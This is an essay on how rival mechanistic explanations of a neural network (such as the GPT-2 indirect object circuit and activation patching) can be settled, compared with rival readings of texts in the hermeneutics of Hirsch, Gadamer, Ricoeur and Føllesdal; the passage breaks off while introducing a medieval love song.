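# When mechanistic explanations of one neural network disagree: what lets interpretability findings accumulate

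## What is a mechanistic explanation, and when do two of them disagree?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure and alter what happens inside a network and try to state, in terms a person can follow, the procedure that leads from input to output. They have to work this out because engineers write only the program that trains the network. Training then sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody has a description of how the finished network works. Chris Olah coined the name in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the analysis of internal parts from the then-dominant computer vision methods, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier.

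Researchers who study the same network sometimes explain it differently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other about one mechanism, and it took a third paper to show that each was partly right. Scholars of literature, law and scripture have argued for much longer over rival readings of a single text. In their fields and in interpretability, whether findings can build on one another depends on what counts as settling a dispute, which depends on what the rival claims are about.

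### Inside a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input to the network. The neurons' outputs for a particular input to the network are called activations.

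Most language models use a design called the transformer. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Blocks of neurons read from and write to the stream at each position separately. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. At the end, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that this layout suits mechanistic analysis because every component adds its output to the same stream, so one can ask what each contributed.

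### What and where

A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour makes two claims, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" and the "where". The "what" is an algorithm, simpler than the network, that tracks the network's internal computation. The "where" is the set of components that carry out the algorithm, together with a rule for reading its steps off their activations. Some work called "mechanistic" doesn't fit this description. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the word, the loosest of which covers all interpretability research on AI. The narrowest requires a causal explanation, one that implies something about what happens when someone interferes with the network.

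One of the most studied examples is a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this in three steps: it finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. The paper attributed these steps to 26 heads in seven groups, including heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention away from it, and "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output. The 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour.

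### Testing by interference

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on a typical value other than zero, so the damage can have little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but loses which name occurs twice. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, the margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because heads that do not normally copy the name started copying it.

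Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one the same component has on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the original sentence and a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is John. They run the network on the altered version and save its activations. Then they run it on the original, overwrite one head's activation with the saved one, let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the scores move from Mary towards John. They repeat this for every head of interest.

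Copying from the altered run into the original tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, and copying from the original into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore that answer. The two tests can give different lists of components. The first misses two heads that can each do a job alone, because spoiling one leaves the other working. The second misses two heads that are both needed, because restoring one is not enough. The choice of altered prompt also limits what an experiment can find. Replacing Mary with Alice finds the parts that store which names occur, whereas swapping the roles of giver and recipient, with the names left in place, finds the parts that track the recipient.

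Some authors use "interchange intervention" as a synonym for patching. In the stricter usage, the experimenter makes the same swap in both the network and the proposed algorithm, then compares the results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the swap for any causal model as running the model on a base input while fixing certain variables at the values they would have on a source input.

If the algorithm has a variable for the repeated name, and someone believes a certain group of heads stores it, we can test that belief with a pair of sentences. The base is the Mary and John sentence, and the source is "When Mary and Alice went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the repeated name is Mary. If we set the variable to Mary while the algorithm runs on the base, it discards Mary and outputs John, which is the right answer to neither sentence. We then copy the activations of those heads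 from the network's source run into its base run. If the network also outputs John, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair. If the heads stored the final answer instead, the network would output Alice. The share of pairs on which the two outputs agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy, the measure that *PLOT* (2026) and much other work in this line uses. How to match activations to an algorithm's variables in the first place is a separate and hard question.

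### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it fits the network in either of two ways. In circuit research, the word usually means that the circuit reproduces the network's output when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. It was 3.56 for the full network and 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the network's performance. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this match in output behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer.

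An explanation can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe the process that produces them. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the standard sentence, between the trip to the store and John giving the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the three-step algorithm discards both and has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still ranked Mary above John about 89 per cent of the time. The isolated circuit favoured Mary by a larger margin than the full network did, 2.72 against 2.12. When a further sentence mentioned Mary a third time, the margins were 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full network.

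Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's surplus accuracy to how experimenters isolate it, which is by ablating every path outside it. The only remaining path into the heads that detect repetition starts from the second "John". Those heads therefore can't flag any other name, and the circuit gets the answer right by a route that the full network does not use. The three-step account may still hold for the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, but this finding rules it out as a general description of how GPT-2 small finds the recipient. It also suggests that a close match between a circuit's output and the network's is rather weak evidence that the two work the same way.

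### Four kinds of apparent disagreement

Two explanations can conflict only if they concern the same network, meaning the same trained weights. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random starting point. All ten did the indirect object task with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy, but the number of heads needed to carry the answer varied. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five. Researchers who explained different runs would therefore give different accounts, all of which could be correct.

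Even for a single network, explanations can differ in their target behaviour, their level of description, the location they name or the algorithm they propose. We can illustrate these differences using a hypothetical small network that completes sentences such as "Three days after Tuesday is" with the correct weekday.

Two explanations can point to different heads because they explain different target behaviours. One researcher might explain why the network outputs Friday rather than another day, while another explains why it outputs a weekday rather than a month. This mismatch can be easy to miss when both use the same name for the task. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while He and colleagues find that three are enough in the same model on the same task. But Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that can do the whole task with the others silenced. He and colleagues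 looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from a second prompt at the final position, make the network prefer that prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Three heads can be enough for this even if many others helped compute the answer.

*Level of description.* One account of the weekday network is that it adds three to the number of the day and starts again after seven. Another is that certain neurons turn an arrow through three sevenths of a circle. If turning the arrow is how the network adds, both accounts are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision researcher David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers can still disagree about which level to choose, even when their descriptions are all accurate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a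 Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice should be treated as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method returned a promising result.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour (the target) and simplify the network in the same way (the level), but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that differ in target or level are therefore never incompatible in this sense.

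*Location.* Suppose two researchers agree that the weekday network adds, but one places the addition in the third layer and the other in the sixth. If each means that the addition happens only there, at least one of them is wrong. Otherwise both may be right, because a network can do the same job in two places, and a researcher who finds one may stop looking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in their connections, but the connections found for only one group of words mostly worked for the other groups too. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A difference in connections alone is therefore poor evidence of a different mechanism.

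Two explanations can disagree about which algorithm a network uses. One researcher might think the weekday network counts forward a day at a time, while another thinks it looks up the answer in a stored table with an entry for each pairing of day and number. Both explanations predict the same output for every input, but they predict different internal steps, since counting from Tuesday to Friday passes through Wednesday and Thursday and a lookup skips them. Ablating the relevant layer would ruin the answer in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right. Hu and colleagues make the general point that an intervention may show that a component matters but not what it does, and that settling the question takes a test on which the rival explanations differ.

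Wang and colleagues ran such a test on the heads that steer attention away from John. These heads might pass on the name itself or the position where it first occurred, and in ordinary sentences both signals point to the same word. The researchers constructed inputs in which the signals conflicted and found that both operate and that position has the greater effect. Before this test, two papers that each proposed one of the signals would have seemed to contradict each other.

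### Cumulative findings

Findings are cumulative when later work can reuse them, correct them, or derive them as special cases of a better account. Barez and colleagues do not think interpretability has reached this point. They complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, and they think the field needs common evaluation standards to grow from "a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline".

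Findings about the indirect object circuit have accumulated to some extent. Nainani and colleagues narrowed the scope of the three-step account, but when they searched for new circuits on their longer sentences, they recovered every head of the original circuit, with some added connections. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the head groups published in 2022 as its reference circuit. This kind of reuse is probably the least demanding form of accumulation, because a circuit can serve as a benchmark for years without researchers settling what it computes.

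When findings fail to accumulate, new papers add explanations without ruling out earlier ones. One team would publish the counting account of the weekday network, another the lookup table, and a third some mixture of the two, each with a high score on its own test sentences. Nobody would check whether a state for Wednesday appears on the way from Tuesday to Friday, so a newcomer who wanted to build on the work would have to choose an account by taste.

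## What makes one reading of a text more valid than another?

Choosing between readings by taste also troubled the American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch. In *Objective Interpretation*, Hirsch (1960) accused the criticism of his day of subjectivism and relativism. He hoped that a clearer idea of interpretation could help critics make literary study "a corporate enterprise and a progressive discipline". He later expanded the argument into a book, *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). His chief opponent became the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who wrote *Truth and Method* (1975; first published in German in 1960). Hirsch wanted a standard by which critics could prefer one reading to another. Gadamer, who was asking what happens whenever anyone understands anything, denied that the author's intention could be that standard.

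### Meaning and significance

Hirsch distinguishes a text's meaning from its significance, which people confuse when they ask what a text means. The meaning is what the words represent, and it stays the same. The significance is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's values or current problems, and it changes when those change. Hirsch adapts the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege and illustrates it with the sentence "There is a unicorn in the garden". The sentence is normally false but would become true if a unicorn appeared there. Its meaning must be the same in both cases, or we could not say that the same sentence had changed from false to true.

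Hirsch's literary example is a couplet by the seventeenth-century poet Andrew Marvell: "My vegetable love should grow / Vaster than empires and more slow". René Wellek, co-author of an influential handbook of literary theory, had used these lines to show that meanings change. Marvell probably meant a love that grows as plants do, whereas a modern reader can hardly help thinking of a cabbage. Hirsch answers that Wellek had to tell the two senses apart to describe the change. The cabbage belongs to the significance of the lines, and readers may enjoy it once they have understood what Marvell wrote.

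First Things' *Meaning and Significance* objects that the example requires only a reader who can keep both Marvell's time and the present in mind, not a fixed meaning. That seems right, because two senses can differ without either being permanent. But a reader who says what "vegetable" meant to Marvell is making a claim that could be wrong, and Hirsch needs little more than that for his argument.

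### Why the author?

Hirsch wants meaning to stay fixed so that readings have something to be right or wrong about. If a text's meaning changed with its readers, a statement about it could be true only for a moment, and a critic's article would be out of date before it was printed. If each reader's outlook determined the meaning, there might be as many meanings as readers. Hirsch doesn't think the broad agreement among readers of one period counts against his view. He thinks they agree about significance because they share the same concerns, and that they can do so only if they have first understood the same thing.

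Hirsch still has to show that the fixed thing is what the author meant. He lists other candidates, including what the author's contemporaries would have understood, what the rules of the language allow and what the best critics prefer. He rejects these because marks on a page represent nothing until somebody means something by them. As Public Discourse quotes him, a text must represent "somebody's meaning", and if it isn't the author's it is the critic's. Critics differ, and nothing in the text is a reason to prefer one critic's meaning to another's, but all of them can aim at the author's. David J. Gordon (1980) stresses that, for Hirsch, critics can't deduce this standard from a text. They have to choose it, and the reason to choose it is that it gives them a common target.

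Hirsch argues that an interpreter can understand what an author meant without reliving the author's experience, which answers the objection that an author's thoughts are out of reach. He draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl. If I look at a box, shut my eyes and look again, I have had two experiences of one box. Similarly, an author and a reader can go through quite different mental processes and still mean the same thing. Hirsch also excludes an author's private associations from verbal meaning, which covers only what other people could gather from the words under the shared rules of the language.

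In *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, Madison (1988) considers Hirsch's argument circular. Madison says that Hirsch assumes valid interpretation must copy an independent object, without asking whether interpretation can be knowledge of that kind, and then claims that the author's meaning is determinate, unchanging and always identical with itself, as such an object would need to be. Madison adds that Hirsch relies on Husserl's early work and ignores the later view that an object has no meaning apart from a consciousness to which it appears.

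The objection is serious if Hirsch claims to have proved that a fixed meaning exists. It is weaker if he only chooses the author's meaning as the goal of interpretation, because readers can pursue the same goal and compare their attempts without ever being sure that anyone has reached it.

### Validation and its four criteria

Hirsch divides interpretation into guessing and testing. There are no rules for guessing what a text means. In testing, which he calls validation, critics compare the guesses. Since nobody can check a reading directly against the author's meaning, a critic can show only that one reading is more probable than its rivals on the available evidence. That judgment can be reasonable and still wrong, and new evidence may reverse it.

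The book also explains that we make such a judgement by estimating what we don't know about one case from what is usual in a class of similar cases. A narrower class gives a better estimate.

Hirsch's 1960 essay gives four criteria for judging a reading. A reading has legitimacy if the public norms of the language permitted it when the author wrote. It has correspondence if it accounts for every component of the wording. It has generic appropriateness if it suits the kind of text, so a critic should not look in a scientific paper for the allusions found in casual talk. Hirsch admits that this criterion is "highly presumptive", because an interpreter can easily mistake the genre.

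These three tests rule out some bad readings, but they usually leave several possible when scholars dispute a text. Critics then judge coherence by asking which reading makes the parts fit together best. But the reader needs some idea of the whole to settle what the parts mean. Someone who expects a poem to be ironic will find ironic words in it, and those words will then seem to confirm the expectation. This mutual dependence of part and whole is called the hermeneutic circle, and it means that a mistaken reading can produce the evidence that seems to support it.

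Hirsch still uses coherence as a criterion, but he argues that a reading is coherent only relative to a context, so critics have to establish which context is likely. He thinks they do this by reconstructing the author's "stance," the outlook that disposed the author to mean certain kinds of thing.

### Two readings of eight lines

William Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" has two stanzas. The first describes a time when the speaker, as if asleep, had "no human fears" and "she" seemed beyond "the touch of earthly years". In the second she has no motion or force, neither hears nor sees, and is "Roll'd round in earth's diurnal course / With rocks and stones and trees!" Critics usually call her Lucy, after the girl in other poems Wordsworth wrote within a few months of it.

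The American critic Cleanth Brooks thought the ending expresses the speaker's shock at how inert she is. In his reading, the planet whirls her like any other object, among things that are lifeless or fixed to one spot, and earthly time holds her in "its most powerful and horrible image". The English critic F. W. Bateson read the same lines as a consoling climax. Lucy "is actually more alive now that she is dead", because she has joined the life of nature and is no longer merely a human "thing".

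Both readings pass Hirsch's first three tests. Neither gives a word a sense it lacked in 1800, neither leaves a line unexplained, and both treat the poem as a short lyric about a death. Both are also coherent. For Brooks, the second stanza destroys the first stanza's illusion, because the woman who seemed safe from time is now subject to it. For Bateson, the first stanza describes a limited human life and the second something grander.

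Wellek had held that the best interpretation is the most inclusive one, which would suggest combining Brooks's and Bateson's readings. According to Pettersson's *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics* (2002), Hirsch chose the example to show that this can't be done. The rocks and trees cannot be both chiefly dead matter and chiefly living nature, and the last line cannot be both mainly horrifying and mainly consoling. A critic who says that the poem hovers between the two is offering a third reading, which contradicts both Brooks and Bateson.

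Hirsch decides between the readings by looking outside the poem, at what Wordsworth was likely to mean by rocks, stones and trees. He writes that Wordsworth, judging by what scholars know of his attitudes at the time, probably regarded them as "deeply alive, as part of the immortal life of nature". Bitter irony and inconsolable grief were not typical of Wordsworth then. Hirsch therefore judges Bateson's reading more probable, although he thinks Bateson overstates it. He also concedes that a poet's usual attitudes don't necessarily apply to every poem.

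This is thin evidence, as Pettersson says. Hirsch offers hardly any documents. He dates the poem to 1799, but Wordsworth most likely wrote it in late 1798. He also says Bateson based his reading on the poet's outlook, but Bateson argued from the words of the poem, as Brooks did.

Pettersson then does some of the work that Hirsch left undone. "Tintern Abbey", which Wordsworth wrote in July 1798, describes "a motion and a spirit" that "rolls through all things". In a skating scene in *The Prelude*, from about the same time as the Lucy poem, the cliffs wheel past as if the earth were visibly turning on "her diurnal round". These parallels are close in date and wording, and in "Tintern Abbey" the rolling motion belongs to a living presence. In April 1799, after learning of his infant son's death, Samuel Taylor Coleridge copied the Lucy poem into a letter, and Pettersson thinks the poem gave him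 some comfort. Pettersson ends with what he calls a "qualified Batesonian reading".

Some of the outside evidence can support either reading. Wordsworth had studied Newton's physics at Cambridge, and Pettersson finds elation in the poem's picture of the turning earth. Another critic, Geoffrey Durrant, sees the same Newtonian universe in the poem and concludes that destructive forces prevail there.

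The choice of comparison class raises a similar difficulty, because Hirsch's rule that a narrower class is better evidence doesn't determine which way to narrow it. Comparing "A slumber" with poems about death in general would favour grief, while comparing it with Wordsworth's nature poetry of 1798 favours consolation. But "She dwelt among th' untrodden ways", another Lucy poem from the end of that year, closes on the speaker's sense of loss, so taking the Lucy poems as the class gives Brooks some support. Pettersson points out, however, that Wordsworth never treated the Lucy poems as a set. He later put "She dwelt" among his poems of the affections and "A slumber" among his poems of the imagination, alongside "Tintern Abbey".

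P. D. Juhl, who shared Hirsch's belief in the author's intention, tried to settle the matter from the poem's wording. He argued in 1980 that the choice between the readings depends on whether the last lines describe gentle or violent motion. He reasoned that "in earth's diurnal course" suggests gentle motion, so Wordsworth probably intended it. Pettersson objects that Juhl infers the intention from the wording and then uses the intention to support a reading of the wording.

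One of Brian Caraher's three readings, in his book about this poem, shows how permissive the criterion of legitimacy is. He takes "my spirit" as the subject of the first line, so that the spirit seals the slumber, and he reads the poem as the speaker's confession to a murder. The grammar allows this construction. Pettersson is not entirely convinced, and the main objection to the reading is that Wordsworth is unlikely to have written such a poem, although Caraher cites a Romantic tradition of death fantasies in its favour.

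Hirsch's method did not firmly settle the disagreement here, but it made clear what evidence could help resolve it. When a critic who accepts his standard corrects a date, produces a letter or finds a closer parallel, the probability of each reading changes for everyone. Coherence alone can't decide between the two readings, because both already make the poem coherent.

### Betti's canons

The Italian jurist Emilio Betti defended objectivity in interpretation before Hirsch, who drew on him. Oliva (2021) explains in *Meaning and Spirit in Betti's Hermeneutics* that Betti thought interpreters deal with "representative forms", the lasting objects in which a mind has expressed itself. In his view, interpreters have to grasp the meaning of these forms from inside and add nothing foreign to it.

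Betti turned this aim into four canons. Two concern the work being interpreted. Interpreters must draw the meaning out of the work and judge it by the work's own standards, and they must understand the parts through the whole and the whole through the parts. The other two concern the interpreters, who must retrace the creative process in present-day experience and bring their own outlook into harmony with the author's.

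The canons guide an interpreter's work, but they are less useful for judging between two interpreters who both followed them, as Brooks and Bateson could each claim to have done. Under the last two canons, the interpreter's own experience also contributes to the result. Pérez-Lasserre, in *Hermenéutica objetiva*, sees a tension here in Betti's position. Betti accepts that human beings are historical, yet because he wants objectivity, he separates a knowing subject from an independent object, as the positivism he meant to overcome did.

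### What Gadamer thinks understanding involves

Gadamer argues that nobody comes to a text with an empty mind. A reader already knows a language, expects the text to make sense and has some notion of what a poem or a statute is for. Gadamer calls these expectations prejudgements (in German *Vorurteil*, which ordinarily means "prejudice"). They may be true or false, and readers can't know in advance which are which. Nor can readers set them all aside, because they would have nothing to start from. Brooks's reading appeared in an essay called "Irony as a Principle of Structure". Gadamer would probably not count Brooks's expectation of irony as a fault in itself, because it allowed Brooks to notice certain things in the poem.

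Readers' prejudgements come largely from history, and some come from the text's own influence. Gadamer uses the term "effective history" for the effects of a work and its past interpretations, which have helped to form the people who now read it. For example, Harold Bloom and Lionel Trilling, whom Pettersson quotes, said that after Wordsworth the prevalent subject of poetry was the poet's own subjectivity. If they are right, modern readers approach "A slumber" with expectations about poetry that Wordsworth helped to create.

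Gadamer gives the example of a 1960s history of Arctic peoples in North America. He says readers fifty or a hundred years later will find it outdated, partly because they will know more and interpret the sources more correctly. But they will also see that historians of the 1960s read the sources differently because they had different questions and interests.

A horizon, in Gadamer's usage, is everything a person can see from a particular standpoint. It has limits, but it moves as the person moves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)*, Gadamer denies that past and present have two closed horizons that a reader could move between. Readers reconstruct the outlook of an old text with their own concepts, which changes their own outlook. Gadamer calls this the fusion of horizons.

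Gadamer's most disputed conclusion, which he draws from law, is that applying a text is part of understanding it. The usual view is that people understand a text first and then apply it to the case in hand. For Gadamer, a judge comes to understand an old law by working out what it requires in a present case. A legal historian has no case to decide, but still has to connect the law's world with the present in order to say what the law meant. Gadamer accepts that their tasks differ, but questions whether the law's legal meaning could be different for them.

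If relating a text to the present is part of understanding it, as Gadamer holds, then Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance needs revision, because readers don't first find the meaning and then ask why it matters. Gadamer also rejects Hirsch's use of the author's intention as the standard for interpretation. He argues that the experience of a work of art always goes beyond any one person's horizon, including the artist's, so the author's mind "is not admissible as a yardstick" for what the work means.

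### The charge of relativism

Betti complained that Gadamer had taken away the text's independence and left each interpreter free to find whatever meaning the present required. He accepted that judges must apply what they interpret, but thought historians should interpret without applying. *Hermeneutics as rigorous science according to Emilio Betti (1890-1968)* observes that Betti, a jurist, modelled understanding on the detached work of the philologist. Gadamer had trained as a philologist but took the judge as his model.

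*Emilio Betti versus Hansas-Georgas Gadameris* (2012) defends Gadamer against Betti's complaint. It argues that Gadamer treats the text as independent of its interpreter, as well as of its author and first readers. This only partly answers Betti, because a text can count against some interpretations and still be compatible with two that conflict.

Hirsch attacked Gadamer in a 1965 article, reprinted in his book. Gadamer had written that later readers do not understand a text better, only differently. Hirsch thought this erased the difference between understanding a text and misunderstanding it, and wrote that there was little point in writing books about texts without a principle for telling valid interpretations from invalid ones. He also objected to Gadamer's "fusion of horizons", in which readers combine the text's perspective with their own. Hirsch thought readers could do this only if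 they had first grasped the text's perspective, which Gadamer denied they could do.

Gadamer could reply to this last point that readers do grasp it, but always through their own concepts. Hirsch could accept that and still hold that readers with different concepts grasp the same thing, as with the box. They agree that every act of understanding happens at a particular time to a particular person, but disagree about whether what is understood stays the same.

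Gadamer answered the general charge in a letter to Betti, and again in the foreword to his second edition, by saying that he was not proposing a method. He was describing what happens in all understanding, whether or not people approve of it. His concern was "what happens to us over and above our wanting and doing". He did not deny that scholars need methods, but he left the general theory of them to Betti, who he said had done it well. The legal historian has ways of avoiding mistakes, and Gadamer wrote that he agreed with the historian entirely about these, but his own interest began once error had been avoided.

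This answer deals with the accusation that Gadamer recommends prejudice or invites readers to read however they like. He says that correct interpretation must guard against "arbitrary fancies" and keep its attention on "the things themselves". But the answer doesn't cover his claim that the author's mind is inadmissible as a yardstick. That claim is a rule about what may count as a standard, and a description of how people understand can't establish such a rule by itself. Even if people always read from their own historical position, they might still do better to aim at what the author meant.

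The answer also leaves Hirsch's practical question unresolved. If prejudgement and application are part of every reading, they are part of both Brooks's and Bateson's and give no reason to prefer either. Gadamer writes of correct and arbitrary interpretation, which implies that some readings are better than others, but he says little about how to identify the better ones. Madison, who sides with Gadamer against Hirsch, concedes that Gadamer offers very little on criteria.

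Gadamer offers two possible tests. He writes that understanding has failed if the details do not harmonise with the whole, but both readings of Wordsworth pass this test of coherence. He also suggests that time often helps to separate the prejudgements that lead to understanding from those that lead to misunderstanding. Brooks and Bateson published their readings around 1950, so their contemporaries could not have used this second test. Pettersson could use it by 2002, but he still turned to Wordsworth's other poems and education, and the dates of composition, to decide between the readings.

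## Can a reading be tested like a scientific hypothesis?

Brooks and Bateson could both make Wordsworth's poem cohere because of the hermeneutic circle, the mutual dependence of part and whole. If every reading depends on this circle, it is hard to see how a text could ever count against a reading. Mantzavinos writes in *Hermeneutics* that the German philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to draw attention to the circle, in 1808. *What is the hermeneutical circle* notes that earlier writers treated the interplay of part and whole as a basic requirement of coherence, and that it became a "problem" only in the nineteenth century.

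### How a reading confirms itself

The hermeneutic circle makes it hard to start reading a difficult text. The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller gives an example in a 1979 essay, published in Spanish as *La canción de Walther von der Vogelweide acerca de un amor* (2020). In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein often argues with an imaginary opponent. When Stegmüller first read the book, the opponent always seemed right and Wittgenstein's replies seemed baffling or absurd. Readers can't follow Wittgenstein until they know that he connects the meaning of a word with its use, which they can learn only by reading the book.

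Readers usually get past this difficulty by trying an assumption, noticing which passages it leaves senseless, and trying another. An assumption that never seems to fail is more worrying. Suppose a letter of reference says, "You will be lucky to get her to work for you." A reader who thinks the letter is sincere will take the sentence as praise, while one who suspects a veiled warning will take it as a complaint about laziness. Each reading will seem to confirm the assumption that produced it. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Mantzavinos quotes, wrote that our grounds for a reading "can only be other readings".

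Each reader of the letter has interpreted a sentence that allows two interpretations, and neither has used a conclusion as its own premise. If the letter went on, "I would hire her again tomorrow", the suspicious reader would find it much harder to defend their interpretation. The circle therefore makes confirmation easy to find but doesn't guarantee it, and a theory of testing has to explain how readers can find the sentences that are hard to fit to their interpretations.

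### Guessing and arguing

In *The Model of the Text* (1971), the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur asked how far the social sciences could borrow the methods of textual interpretation. He agreed with Hirsch that a reading begins as a guess and then needs validation. But he thought that writing separates what a text says from what its author meant, so he did not judge a reading by the author's meaning.

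Ricoeur thinks readers have to guess because the sentences of a text don't all matter equally, and the text doesn't mark which ones are central. He compares reading to looking at a solid object, which nobody can see from every side at once. Another reader may treat a different sentence as central and reach a different interpretation of the whole.

Critics validate a guess by gathering clues of different kinds and arguing from them as lawyers do. *Eye Exercise* quotes Ricoeur's description of this as "a logic of uncertainty and of qualitative probability". Ricoeur places this logic between dogmatism and scepticism. Validation can show that a reading is more probable than its rivals, as Hirsch also held, but it can't give the proof of truth that a dogmatist expects. A text also offers only "a limited field of possible constructions", and some of these are better than others, so the sceptic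 is wrong to treat all readings as equally good.

Ricoeur knew that a guess might shape the evidence that validates it. His answer draws on Karl Popper, who held that scientists test a theory by trying to refute it. In interpretation, Ricoeur says, the conflict between readings serves as refutation. Someone who reads the reference letter as a warning may pass over the sentence about hiring her again, but an opponent who reads the letter as praise will point that sentence out.

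A rival reading is usually less decisive than a failed experiment. Brooks and Bateson disagreed about which features of the poem mattered most, and Ricoeur considers that judgement itself a guess. He also concedes that his comparison with law breaks down at the end of a trial. A judge can close a case because the state enforces the verdict, but literary criticism has no final verdict, and Ricoeur says we would call it violence if somebody imposed one.

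### The Strange Passenger

In "Hermeneutics and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method" (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal made the stronger claim that interpreters use the same method as natural scientists but apply it to meaningful material. In the hypothetico-deductive method, a researcher proposes a hypothesis, works out what should follow from it together with accepted beliefs, and checks whether it does. The method concerns how researchers justify a hypothesis, so it doesn't matter how they thought of it. A reader's expectations are therefore a harmless source of hypotheses if those hypotheses have consequences that could turn out false.

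Føllesdal's example comes from Henrik Ibsen's verse play *Peer Gynt* (1867). In the last act, Peer is sailing home to Norway as an old man when a pale passenger he has never seen before appears beside him in the dark. The stranger looks forward to a shipwreck and asks for Peer's corpse, because he wants to find the seat of dreams. After the ship sinks, the stranger reappears in the water, asks whether Peer has ever felt dread in earnest, and assures him that nobody dies in the middle of a fifth act. Critics have interpreted the Strange Passenger as dread, death, the Devil and Ibsen himself.

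Each reading leads us to expect different things. If the passenger is dread, his question about dread makes sense, but his request for a corpse is odd. If he is death, he should want the corpse, though it is less clear why he would reassure Peer. Peer suspects he is the Devil, and the passenger answers by asking whether the Devil would light a lantern for someone travelling through fear. That counts against his being the Devil, unless he is lying. The remark about the fifth act best fits the reading that he is Ibsen, since a playwright knows which act it is and might also want to open up a character to see where his dreams come from.

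Evidence can also come from outside the play. When the critic Clemens Petersen identified the passenger with dread, Ibsen protested in a letter to the writer Bjørnstjerne Bjørnson that he had never thought of this and had added the scene on a whim. Mantzavinos counts an author's statements about a work as evidence for testing a reading, along with the author's other works, the rhymes and the frequency of words. For Hirsch, the letter would nearly rule out Petersen's reading. For Ricoeur, it would carry less weight, because the scene may present dread whether or not Ibsen thought of it. Critics using Føllesdal's method check the consequences of a hypothesis, but they still have to agree on what the hypothesis is about.

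Another difficulty is that the reading "the passenger is death" implies nothing about what he will say until we add assumptions about how Ibsen would write such a character. If the prediction fails, a critic can give up one of these assumptions and keep the reading. Scientists can do the same when an experiment contradicts their hypothesis, but they can often check their assumptions independently, whereas a critic may have no similar scene to compare.

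Mantzavinos discusses a logical problem with the method, which Oliver Scholz calls the relevance problem. Evidence that supports a hypothesis also seems to support that hypothesis joined to any unrelated claim consistent with it. The request for a corpse would then support the claim that the passenger is death and the ship's cook is a spy. Scholz would have critics choose the reading that best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos doubts that people agree on what makes an explanation best, and relies on critical discussion between interpreters instead. Discussion should be enough in this example, because anyone can see that the reading explains just as much without the claim about the cook.

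### A love song and a quasar

A hypothesis can only be tested against data that don't already contain it. Stegmüller examined this requirement by comparing a dispute about a medieval German love song with one about an astronomical object.

The song, by Walther von der Vogelweide, survives in three manuscripts. In the opening stanza, a man at a dance offers a girl a garland and says he would give her jewels if he had them. In the next, one of them offers the other their best garland and proposes that the two pick red and white flowers on a distant heath. Then the girl accepts what the man offered, blushes and bows. Blossoms fall on the couple in the grass, he laughs for joy, and he wakes from a dream. All that summer he has to look into the eyes of every girl he meets, in case she is the girl from the dream.

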